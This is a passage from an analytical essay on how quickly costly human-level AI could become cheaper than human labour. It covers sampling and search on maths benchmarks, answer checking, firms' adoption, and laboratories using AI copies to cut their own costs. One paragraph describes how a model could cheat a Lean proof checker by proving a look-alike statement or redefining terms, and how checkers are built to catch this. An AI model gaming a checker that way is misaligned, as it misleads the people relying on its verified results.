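Someone also has to buy the product while it is expensive. Satellite builders bought solar cells when "cost was of little concern" (Stone 1993, *Photovoltaics*), and governments paid for the first genomes to be sequenced. Cultured meat has no such buyer. FoodNavigator reports that suppliers will cut the price of growth liquid only after they receive firm orders, but meat companies will not place firm orders until the price falls. AI developers already have paying customers, and sales of less capable models help pay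 for the chips and methods that would make human-level AI cheaper.

A new technology has to beat whatever people already use. Cultured meat competes with cheap chicken, and Concorde competed with slower jets that carried more passengers for less money. Genome sequencing had no cheap alternative. Human-level AI would compete with human labour, which is expensive in rich countries and does not get cheaper through mass production. But workers can become more productive by using cheaper, weaker AI. If such tools let an engineer paid $120 an hour finish a two-hour job in one hour, a human-level system has to do the job for $120 instead of $240 to match the engineer's cost.

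### What the comparison leaves open

The historical record favours successes. Nagy and colleagues used only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excludes any invention abandoned after four years. Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Published predictions of breakthroughs help correct the bias towards successes because they include failures. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges those made by MIT's *Technology Review* to have been poor. It recommends watching how fast a technology is already improving, with computer chips as the model. AI inference would pass that test, but with a shorter record of improvement than chips had.

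The choice of cases matters as much. Three of the seven technologies discussed above became cheap, but 43% is not the probability that human-level AI will, because the share depends on which technologies are included. Adding computers and batteries would raise it, and adding nuclear fusion would lower it. Limiting the class to software would give chess much more weight and exclude solar panels. The dates used for each case are also a choice. The price of gold from accelerators looks different if the comparison starts in 1937, and the gap for solar power depends on whether the customer is a satellite or a city.

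A system that starts at 43 times a person's cost would reach parity in 28 years if its cost fell at the average pace of solar panels, in about six years at the average pace of genome sequencing, and in two years at the pace of sequencing in 2008. A system that starts at five times a person's cost would take about 12 years, three years and less than one year, respectively.

AI's price history is better evidence for the first few years, and on most measures its costs are falling faster than the long-run average of either of these technologies. That, along with AI's advantages in mass production and demand, makes a gap of a few years more likely than one of several decades. The historical cases are more useful as a reason not to assume that a fivefold or tenfold yearly fall will last. The cost of sequencing a genome fell only about 2.7-fold a year between 2006 and late 2015, even including its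 sudden drop. At that pace, a system as expensive as o3 was with 1,024 attempts per puzzle would take about seven years to match a person's cost.

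## Whether success by massive sampling and search means cheap human-level AI is near

Some first demonstrations in AI are expensive because the system solves a problem only after a great many tries. Sampling means running a model many times on one problem and choosing among the answers. Search is broader, and includes exploring possible solutions step by step and dropping the unpromising ones. A success of this kind may be a sign that a cheaper system will soon do the same thing in one attempt, or it may show only that someone was willing to buy a lot of computing.

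### The chance of one success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o3 solved a problem from Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath test, once in 32 attempts. If each attempt has a 1/32 chance of success, another 32 attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance would take about 95 attempts.

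One success is weak evidence about p, the chance of solving the problem on each attempt. The 95% confidence interval for one success in 32 runs from 0.08% to 16%, so a solution might take from six attempts to over 1,200 on average. The estimate of 1/32 is probably also too high, because people single out a problem after seeing that a model solved it. Suppose a test has 48 problems and a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each one per attempt. If the model tries every problem 32 times, it will solve at least one of them 78% of the time, and a problem it solved once will appear to have a success rate of 1/32.

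The formula also fails for a whole test if the model's chances differ between problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 made 32 attempts at each of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. It solved 29% of them in one run. With a 29% chance at every problem, it would have solved about half of them at least once in two runs and practically all of them in 32. But it solved only 35% in two runs and 46% in 32. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of attempts per new solution for a buyer who retries only the unsolved problems.

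| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Attempts per new solution since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 3 |
| 2 | 101 | 13 |
| 4 | 114 | 29 |
| 8 | 123 | 78 |
| 16 | 130 | 190 |
| 32 | 134 | 640 |

Epoch then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times, but it solved none of them. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however often it tried, and that all the models of the time together would level off below 70%. A new tool helped more than extra attempts did. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems in 16 runs that no other system had solved, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs.

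### Search needs a good guide

Chollet thinks o3's attempts at the ARC-AGI puzzles were more directed than random guessing. In his account for ARC Prize, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing. It can fetch and apply the one that fits a request, but it cannot combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar task. Chollet thinks o3 can do this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, each of which works like a program written in ordinary language. He believes the underlying model suggests where to look and a second model scores the results. He admitted that this was speculation, as OpenAI had not described how o3 works.

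Scores on the first set of puzzles give this account some support. Years earlier, programs that enumerated possible rules had solved up to 50% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o, which had plenty of knowledge but did no search, solved 5%. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 solved 75.7%, more than either approach had alone.

A rough formula in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) shows why the guide matters so much. The time needed to find a proof by search is about

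T = b^D

where b is the number of choices at each step and D the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, a ten-step proof takes about 10 billion trials. If a good guide narrows the choices to three, it takes about 59,000. The guide may also rule out the right path, in which case the search needs a longer one or fails.

With b choices at each step, a search of T trials can cover log(T) / log(b) steps. Ten times more computing therefore adds one step if there are ten choices, and about two if there are three. This is why performance tends to grow with the logarithm of computing. A buyer must multiply the budget again for each small extension, while a better model extends every search at no extra cost per trial.

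A rare success can still be a good sign if the problem has many steps, because a moderate gain in skill at each step can greatly raise the success rate. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki analysed eleven independent attempts at a Tier 4 problem he had written, which requires seven distinct insights in a row. Only one attempt was right, though the eleven together covered most of the solution. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a success rate of one in eleven would mean the model got each step right about 71% of the time. A successor that got each step right 90% of the time would solve the problem in 48% of attempts.

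By the same arithmetic, a model that fails many times may still be able to solve the problem. In Epoch's example, a problem has ten steps, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, so 132 failures would not show that the model can't solve it.

### Why someone has to check the answers

More attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Epoch could recognise o3's correct answer because it already had the solution, but a person with a new problem would have 32 answers and no solution to check them against. Choosing the most common answer does not help when the right one appears only once.

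Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability q. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The less often a model succeeds, the more accurate the checker must be. If one attempt in 32 is right and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, only 39% of the accepted answers are right. To raise that to 95%, the checker can accept no more than about one wrong answer in 590. If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the limit is about one in 19,000.

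The o3 test on ARC-AGI-1 may be an example of a weak checker. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 left about 24 of the 100 puzzles unsolved, and with 1,024 attempts it solved only half of those. If each attempt at one of the remaining puzzles had even a 0.3% chance of being right, 1,024 attempts would have included a right answer 95% of the time. Either the chance was smaller than that, or o3 found the right answer and submitted another. Chollet warned of the second problem. A computer can test an ordinary program by running it on a puzzle's examples, but it can't test a chain of reasoning that way, so o3 has to rely on another model's evaluation, which may be wrong on unfamiliar material.

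Mathematics has a much better checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe in *FrontierMath Erdős* how a model could still cheat, for example by proving a different statement that resembles the right one, or by redefining a term so that the claim becomes trivial. To prevent this, their checker compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy.

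Using Lean can also be laborious. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page version could cite. Most office work has nothing like Lean, and a person has to judge a contract or a marketing plan.

### Training a cheaper model on the results of search

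The best argument that success by heavy search means cheap AI is near comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained to imitate its own search. Ord describes the process step by step in his essay for Forethought.

The program starts with a network that estimates, for any position, how likely a skilled player is to choose each move and how likely the current player is to win. Two copies of the network then play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program calls the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies, which makes the play much stronger than the network's first guess. The developers then train the network to predict the moves the search favored and the winners of the games. The new network is better than the old one, though not as good as the old one with search. The process then repeats with the new network guiding the search.

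After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero with search was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search.

Without search, the final network still played at about a professional's level with one call per move instead of thousands, so search had led to human-level play that was cheap to run. But its rating was 2,130 points lower than with search, so it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Training can make a good part of what search achieves cheap to run while leaving the rest expensive.

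Go was also unusually well suited to the method. Its rules decide who won every game, so the developers could check results perfectly with almost no computation and generate as many new games as they liked. In a language model, long reasoning would replace the game search. Ord warns that the process might stop producing gains early, need a much larger model at each round or take years of engineering. He suggests that a model could write and edit many drafts of an essay and keep the best for training, but a model would then have to judge them.

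How much training it takes to replace a given amount of search is less clear. Ord's 0.7 rule is based on a range in which ten times more inference is equivalent to 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pre-training. That range comes from a 2021 study by Andy Jones and a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, both of which predate reasoning models.

The o3 test gives a rough check on these estimates, because its high setting used 172 times as much computing as its low setting. The estimates imply that a model would need 13 to 172 times more pre-training to reach the high setting's score with the low setting's inference. Pre-training computing grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and at that pace reaching that level would take 1.6 to 3.2 years. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the score after 14 months for less than the low setting's price, so other improvements must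 have contributed, including any gains from training on similar puzzles.

Newer evidence suggests that each doubling of sampling attempts replaces less training than the one before. On FrontierMath, the first doubling of GPT-5's attempts raised the share of problems solved by 5.4 percentage points, and the fifth raised it by 1.5.

### How soon ordinary runs caught up

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a high-school contest with six problems worth seven points each. Each answer is a written proof that may run to several pages, according to Scientific American. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that systems from the two companies each solved five of the six problems in 2025 and scored 35 points, the gold-medal threshold. A year earlier, Google had scored 28 with a more specialised system that took longer.

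Scoring more points in less time with a more general method looks like a gain in skill as well as in computing. However, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI did not disclose its cost per problem, so outsiders cannot check Greenblatt's suspicion that the gold medals relied on much more computing at inference.

Half a year later, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reported the cost of similar work. Its open system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for university students, with Lean proofs. The budget was about $50 each for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for another, or about $1,800 in total. On one problem, ten independent attempts failed, but the system succeeded in five rounds when it could use the errors from each round to correct the next attempt. The sampling formula therefore overstates the cost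 of a search like this.

In harder mathematics, general models have sometimes overtaken a purpose-built search system within months. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus runs several AI agents in parallel, coordinates them with an evolutionary algorithm and checks their proofs in Lean. It settled 44 (9%) of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In August 2026, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported results for general models given one run at each of the same conjectures, with a limit of $50. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

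AlphaProof Nexus also settled 9 of 353 statements based on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. DeepMind's researchers later retried those nine with a simpler agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it. It solved them all without the elaborate search, though it cost more on the hardest, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news article.

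Published costs often leave out failures. DeepMind's researchers estimated that a settled sequence conjecture cost about $10 on average, counting only the successes. If each of Opus 4.8's 344 failures used its full $50, they added about $116 to the cost of every conjecture it settled. *h1* (2026), a paper on another theorem prover, also averages costs over successful attempts only. All of its attempts at Erdős problem 125 timed out, so its cost comparison excludes that problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced ten new mathematical results for about $2,000 in computing. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared OpenAI to a lottery winner who mentions the winning ticket but not the others he bought.

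Models became more reliable at solving some FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that they had once solved only occasionally. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved eight of the problems at least once before a series of high-compute runs, and that models in those runs solved all eight again. Each run of GPT-5 Pro solved six. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 of the 48 problems in a single run, while all models across all runs had solved 17. These "Pro" models use a lot of inference compute, so the comparison shows growing reliability more than falling cost. A first solution can also depend on luck. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a new problem apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

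### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The clearest test so far of how much repeated attempts help is the one Adamczewski and Bloom published in September 2026, because they also reported the failures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open problems that he considered especially interesting and difficult. He judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300, and had to produce a Lean proof. Astra solved two, and the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

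Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The table combines these with the first run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so luck played little part there. All 172 attempts at the other 56 problems failed, which suggests that the average chance of success per attempt was below about 1.7%. Astra may be able to solve a few of them with many more attempts, but the data can't distinguish those from problems it would never solve.

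The first run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five solutions, so the three found after the first run cost about $67,000 each. These costs are high compared with a single successful attempt, but not compared with human research. At $120 an hour, $67,000 pays for about 14 weeks of work, and Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931. Even counting the failed attempts, Astra may have cost less than mathematicians would have on the problems it solved.

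On 6 October, five weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI published hundreds of results from a stronger, unreleased model. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by the end of October, many of them in that release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, many problems on which repeated attempts had failed became solvable in a single run within a month or two.

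Counting failed attempts makes the release look less cheap. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group answers one problem and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of Pro thinking. Outsiders can't yet repeat the runs, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

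Results first reached by heavy search have therefore become routine within months to about a year in contest mathematics, on puzzles and on some open problems. This is good evidence for a short affordability gap in work with a reliable checker, but much weaker evidence about most intellectual work, where developers cannot easily tell which of a thousand attempts to train on. Even in mathematics, a proof checker checks only part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and Lean cannot check whether a question is worth asking.

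## What a costly human-level AI would do in the economy

If the first human-level AI costs more than people, most employers will keep their staff until it gets cheaper. Even a cheap AI takes money to install, because the firm has to connect it to its software, rewrite procedures and train people to supervise it. A firm therefore gains by switching a task to AI when

human-cost ratio + K / H < 1

where K is the one-off cost of reorganising the work and H is what the firm would otherwise pay people to do it for as long as the new arrangement lasts. Suppose an AI does an engineer's $240 job for $96, a human-cost ratio of 0.4, and reorganising costs $20,000. If the firm needs the job 100 times, H is $24,000, so reorganising adds 0.83 and the firm should keep the engineer. If it needs the job 1,000 times, reorganising adds only 0.08 and the AI is cheaper.

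### An example with American wages

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers about 155 million American jobs and puts the median wage at $24.51 an hour. Wagedex, which republishes the Bureau's data, lists $15.00 for the 10th percentile, $38.71 for the 75th and $61.81 for the 90th. Suppose an AI can do any of these jobs for $200 per hour of human work, including the cost of failures and checking, and this cost falls fivefold each year.

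| Time since the first system | Cost of the AI per hour of human work | Share of workers paid more than that | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $200 | About 1% | Pediatric surgeons ($241 on average), cardiologists ($219) |
| One year | $40 | About 23% | Most managers (median $60.83) |
| Two years | $8 | Well over 90% | Customer service representatives ($22.40 on average) |

The percentiles stop at the 90th, so the 1% figure is based on the assumption that high pay tapers off above that point as it does between the 75th and the 90th.

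An American worker at the 90th percentile of wages earns about four times as much as one at the 10th. If AI costs keep falling fivefold a year, they will fall by a factor of four in under eleven months. A high starting cost would therefore delay the effect on jobs but do little to spread it out over time.

The Bureau's wages in this example exclude benefits, which add about 45% to an employer's costs by the ratio used in *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). Including benefits raises the first two shares to about 2% and 42%. The data also leave out the self-employed. Many of the jobs are largely physical, including those of 4.3 million home health and personal care aides and 3.9 million fast food and counter workers, so software alone could not do them at any price. Surgeons, at the top of the table, also work with their hands.

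The AI's cost would also differ between jobs. Ord's estimates of GPT-5's hourly cost were much higher for longer software tasks. If the best-paid work is also the hardest for AI, the AI might undercut clerks before it undercuts managers.

Finally, the example assumes that enough chips exist. At $40 an hour, the AI would be cheaper than each of about 36 million American workers. By the earlier estimate, if a copy cost $26 an hour to run, all the AI chips in the world in January 2026 could do the work of only about 6 million full-time employees. Buyers would bid up the AI's price, and many firms would keep their staff.

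### Buyers who would pay more than the wage

A company may pay far more for an AI than for a person if the AI works faster and delay is expensive. Suppose a fault in its payment system costs the company $10,000 an hour. An engineer who takes five hours to fix it and is paid $600 would bring the total cost to $50,600. An AI that fixes it in one hour for $5,000 costs more than eight times as much as the engineer, but the total would be $15,000.

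Sometimes a buyer can't hire a person to do the work in time. A rare specialist may be booked for months, or a regulator's deadline may leave people time to read only a tenth of the documents. The buyer then compares the AI's price with the value of the result rather than with a person's wage.

The value of a result can be far greater than the pay for the hours involved. One reader of Ord's essays argued online that extra inference may matter little in everyday use but a great deal where a result must pass a threshold to be useful. A $100,000 query would be worth buying if it settled an open research problem that a $100 query could not. If such a query works one time in ten and nobody else can solve the problem, the answer must be worth at least $1 million to justify the price.

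Spending on this scale is already realistic, since GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős problems cost about $44,000 each, counting the failures. But a proof rarely earns that much money. GPT-5's results on FrontierMath also levelled off after a few dozen attempts, so a bigger budget does not always produce a good enough answer. The best customers would be firms that can make money from solving hard problems, such as drug companies or AI developers working on their next model.

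Because of these buyers, a costly AI would affect the economy from its first day, though not most people's jobs. They would also pay for the chips and research that make it cheaper.

### What firms paid for AI in 2026

In 2026 some employers reported AI bills as large as salaries. Tom's Hardware reports that the start-up Swan AI, with a team of four, spent over $113,000 on AI in one month. Its chief executive, Amos Bar-Joseph, boasted about the bill on LinkedIn, according to Axios. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some heavy users spend more than $150,000 a month. A software engineer in Stockholm told the newspaper, "I probably spend more than my salary on Claude."

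The engineers still have their jobs, so these bills are not human-cost ratios. An AI tool pays for itself if the extra work an engineer gets done with it is worth more than the bill. The table shows how much extra output that takes for an engineer who earns $120 an hour, or $249,600 a year, assuming her output is worth her pay.

| AI spending | Cost per person per year | Extra output needed |
|---|---|---|
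| Anthropic's estimate for a typical developer, about $200 a month | $2,400 | 1% |
| Uber's cap, $1,500 a month | $18,000 | 7% |
| Swan AI's bill, if every month were the same | $339,000 | 136% |
| The heaviest users, if every month were the same | $1.8 million | 721% |

The first two amounts are easy to justify for a well-paid engineer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce the tokens, has suggested an amount in between. Tom's Hardware reports that he would be "alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 of tokens a year. To cover that cost, the tokens would have to raise the engineer's output by half.

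Some of the spending had little to do with the work. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" to show which colleagues used the most AI. In June, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg for Uber's cap, reported that the company introduced it after its AI budget ran out. So running costs already limit companies' use of AI, though Uber set its limit far below an engineer's salary.

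Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against such caps, saying that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Cohen runs AI Economics, so he has an interest in the question. The article's headline describes a firm that dropped several $60,000 marketing jobs and hired one person on a much higher salary to work with AI agents. If it dropped three jobs and paid the new person $120,000, the change would save money as long as the agents cost less than $60,000 a year.

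### Computer vision was cheap to run but expensive to install

The best-known study of whether AI is worth its cost concerns computer vision, software that recognises things in images. Svanberg and colleagues, most of them at MIT, identified 414 tasks in American businesses that it might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a worker had to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the workers' pay over five years. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for all these tasks.

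In Svanberg and colleagues' estimates, the main expense was building and maintaining the system rather than running it. They assumed that running it would take at most one hour on a rented chip for each hour of human work, which comes to about 40 cents, or less than 2% of the median American wage. Building the system cost $1,765,000, and maintaining it cost $242,840 a year. At their 5% discount rate, the system would have to replace about $631,000 of labour a year to cover those two costs alone. By comparison, the five bakers in their example of a small bakery spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, which is worth $14,000 a year.

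With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the estimated share of pay worth automating rose only to 49%, because most firms have too little of any one task to recover the cost of even a small project. At the original costs, the share would have been 88% if one system could serve the whole economy. The estimates are least certain for the roughly 40% of tasks that need more than 95% accuracy, because the cost model had no data above that level.

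In March 2026, the same research group published a new version, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They found that 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating firm by firm, and only 2.4% was worth automating completely. With one system for the whole economy, the total rose to 99.6%. The low figure does not mean that AI became more expensive after 2024, since the researchers reused the earlier study's data and computing costs.

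In 2026, Fortune used the 23% figure to support executives' claims that AI costs more than their staff. It described the figure as a share of "roles", although the study measured pay for particular tasks. The executives also meant the cost of running AI, which was almost negligible in the study.

Human-level AI would probably be cheaper to install than these systems. The systems Svanberg and colleagues studied had to be specially trained for each task, whereas an AI that can do most intellectual work could learn a firm's products and procedures much as a new employee does. One developer could also sell the same model to every firm, and nearly all the vision work was worth automating under that condition. Running costs would then matter much more than they did for computer vision.

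### Organisation and reliability as the real obstacles

Others argue that price matters little, and that AI will change the economy slowly because firms are slow to reorganise and the systems make too many mistakes. Svanberg and colleagues expect resistance from managers and workers to slow the adoption of even a cheap service, and say that selling one to many separate firms is itself expensive. In their simulation, a service whose reach grew 5% a year would take decades to automate all the vision work it could.

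Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Tom's Hardware cites a February study in which over 80% of companies using AI showed no productivity benefit, though it is unclear from that result whether the cause was price, errors or poor organisation. Epoch AI's November test on its staff's own work is a clearer case, because the leading models would have failed it at any price.

Li and colleagues explain why reliability is expensive. In their model, a small system that sorts images into two classes could replace 80% of the labour on a task. A system 20 times larger, trained on four times the data for five times as many steps, could replace 91%. Firms therefore often do best to buy a fairly good system and have a person finish the work.

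Cheaper models that can do part of a job lower the price that human-level AI has to beat. Suppose a cheap model does 80% of an engineer's $240 job for $20, and she does the rest for $48. A human-level AI then saves money only if it does the whole job for less than $68. If its cost falls fivefold a year, it will reach $68 about nine months after it reaches $240.

The evidence on reliability comes from systems that fall short of human level. Unreliability would be much less of an obstacle for an AI that did most work about as well as people, so today's failures are a poor guide to how fast firms would adopt it. The evidence on organisation is more relevant, because firms would still have to decide who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

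### How long cost alone would delay the effects

The table shows how long an AI would take to become cheaper than a worker on the median American wage. The starting costs are $200, from the wage example, and $5,200, which Ord's 0.7 rule implies if inference has to supply all the remaining progress. The rates of decline are Zhu's slow estimate and the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

| Starting cost per hour of human work | Cost falls 1.7-fold a year | Fivefold | Tenfold |
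|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| $5,200 | 10.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

If costs fell at Epoch AI's rates, cost alone would delay broad effects on employment by about one to three years. A decade's delay would require both the high starting cost and the slow decline. Competition from people using cheaper models could add some months to the delay, and a chip shortage could add more.

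The time firms need to reorganise would not simply add to the delay from cost, because they could start while the AI is still expensive. Suppose reorganising takes five years and the AI becomes as cheap as a worker after two. A firm that begins at once finishes in year five, as it would have if the AI had been cheap from the start, while a firm that waits for the price to fall finishes in year seven. Many firms are already reorganising around weaker AI, so for them the delay from cost would probably be shorter than the table suggests.

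## Using costly human-level AI to do AI research and cut its own cost

An AI laboratory could benefit more than most customers from using its own costly system. Suppose it spends $20 billion a year on serving customers and another $1 billion a year on running copies of a human-level AI as researchers. If the copies find ways to cut the cost of serving customers by 10%, the laboratory saves $2 billion a year. A year of this research would then pay for itself within six months of the cut, regardless of what human researchers would have charged. The system's high cost might therefore fall sooner, because the laboratory can use its few copies to make AI cheaper to run, and each saving lets it run more copies.

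The AI's price still affects how well this works. If a human researcher costs $500,000 a year, $1 billion buys the work of 2,000 researchers when the AI costs the same as a human, but only 200 when it costs 10 times as much and 20 when it costs 100 times as much. A laboratory that could hire those 20 people for $10 million would do so, so at that price the copies make sense only if good researchers are unavailable or slow to hire. The payoff also depends on how much the laboratory spends on serving customers. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on this in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a 10% cut would save about $480 million a year, so $1 billion of research that achieved it would take about two years to pay back.

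However, the copies may need to find only small savings to pay for themselves. METR estimated that a 1% gain on the small training run in the NanoGPT speedrun costs about $2,500 in human labor. At 100 times that price, the same gain would cost $250,000, while cutting a $20 billion annual bill by 1% would save $200 million a year. Even if serving software were 800 times harder to improve than NanoGPT, the copies would earn back their cost in a year.

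### The loop and its condition

The loop has four steps:

1. The laboratory has its copies look for ways to run the model with less computing, such as better serving software or a smaller model that does the same work.
2. It adopts the improvements that pass its tests, and the cost of running a copy falls.
3. It spends the same research budget on more copies.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones are gone.

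Suppose each round halves the cost of a copy, which doubles the number of copies. If each halving takes m times as much research work as the one before, then

time for the next round = (m / 2) × time for the last round

The loop sustains itself only if m is 2 or less, meaning each round's gain at least offsets the greater difficulty of the next. The table shows how long the loop would take to cut costs if the first halving took a year and nothing else made AI cheaper.

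| Research work for each halving, relative to the one before | Time to cut the cost 10-fold | Time to cut it 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 28 years |

Research usually gets harder. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. For AI, they estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year, while the researchers and chips devoted to research have grown at about the same rate. Doubling the inputs has thus roughly doubled efficiency, which corresponds to m = 2. If research needed only copies of the AI, and running costs behaved like training costs, the loop would be at the borderline.

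Tom Davidson, who estimated how many copies of GPT-4 its training chips could run, is among the main proponents of taking such loops seriously. According to a summary of his work by Cunningham and colleagues, he and Daniel Eth estimated in 2025 that software progress would not keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers. AI that does research could change this, since better AI amounts to a larger research workforce. In 2026, Davidson and three co-authors added a feedback loop through revenue, in which better AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, which improve AI further.

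Two loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves can be strong enough together. In the simplified condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive from this work, progress speeds up on its own if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A research loop with a strength of 0.6 and revenue loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would meet that condition. A very expensive AI would weaken the revenue loops, because it would have fewer customers. Ord similarly argued in the Forethought essay that a high running cost would weaken the cycle of profits and more copies.

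Research on cutting the cost of inference is easier to check than other AI research. A laboratory can time serving software in minutes, but it may have to train a large model to find out whether a new design works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, but they warn that such gains can run out. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast. Costs could therefore fall quickly at first, then stop falling once the remaining costs lie in parts that AI cannot yet improve.

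A costly model can also cut costs by producing training data for a cheaper one. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes using heavy inference to generate many proofs and programs, then adding the good ones to the next model's training data. Developers could also have the model grade existing human writing and discard the worst of it. A million worked solutions at $100 each would cost a laboratory $100 million, but it would pay this only once.

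### Copies compete with experiments

A chip running a copy of the AI cannot also run an experiment, and AI research needs many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development computing on final training runs and 90% on experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product.

Dean expects that at the end of 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its computing to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. If each copy needed ten times as much computing as he assumes, the same workforce would take 60%, and after the experiments only 5% would be left for everything else, including training data and customers. If each copy needed 100 times as much, the workforce would need six times the computing the company has.

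Expensive experiments also change how much the price of a copy matters. Suppose each hour of a researcher's work costs $150 and leads to $600 of experiments.

| Human-cost ratio of the copy | Cost of an hour's work | Experiments | Total | Relative to a human researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $600 | $750 | 1 |
| 10 | $1,500 | $600 | $2,100 | 2.8 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $600 | $15,600 | 20.8 |

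A copy that costs ten times as much as a person therefore makes research only 2.8 times as expensive. But once copies cost as much as people, making them free would cut the cost of research by only 20%, so further savings on copies make less difference unless experiments get cheaper too. Some discoveries would lower both costs, since a method that makes a model cheaper to train also makes experiments cheaper.

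Nobody knows how far a laboratory can replace experiments with more or better thinking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

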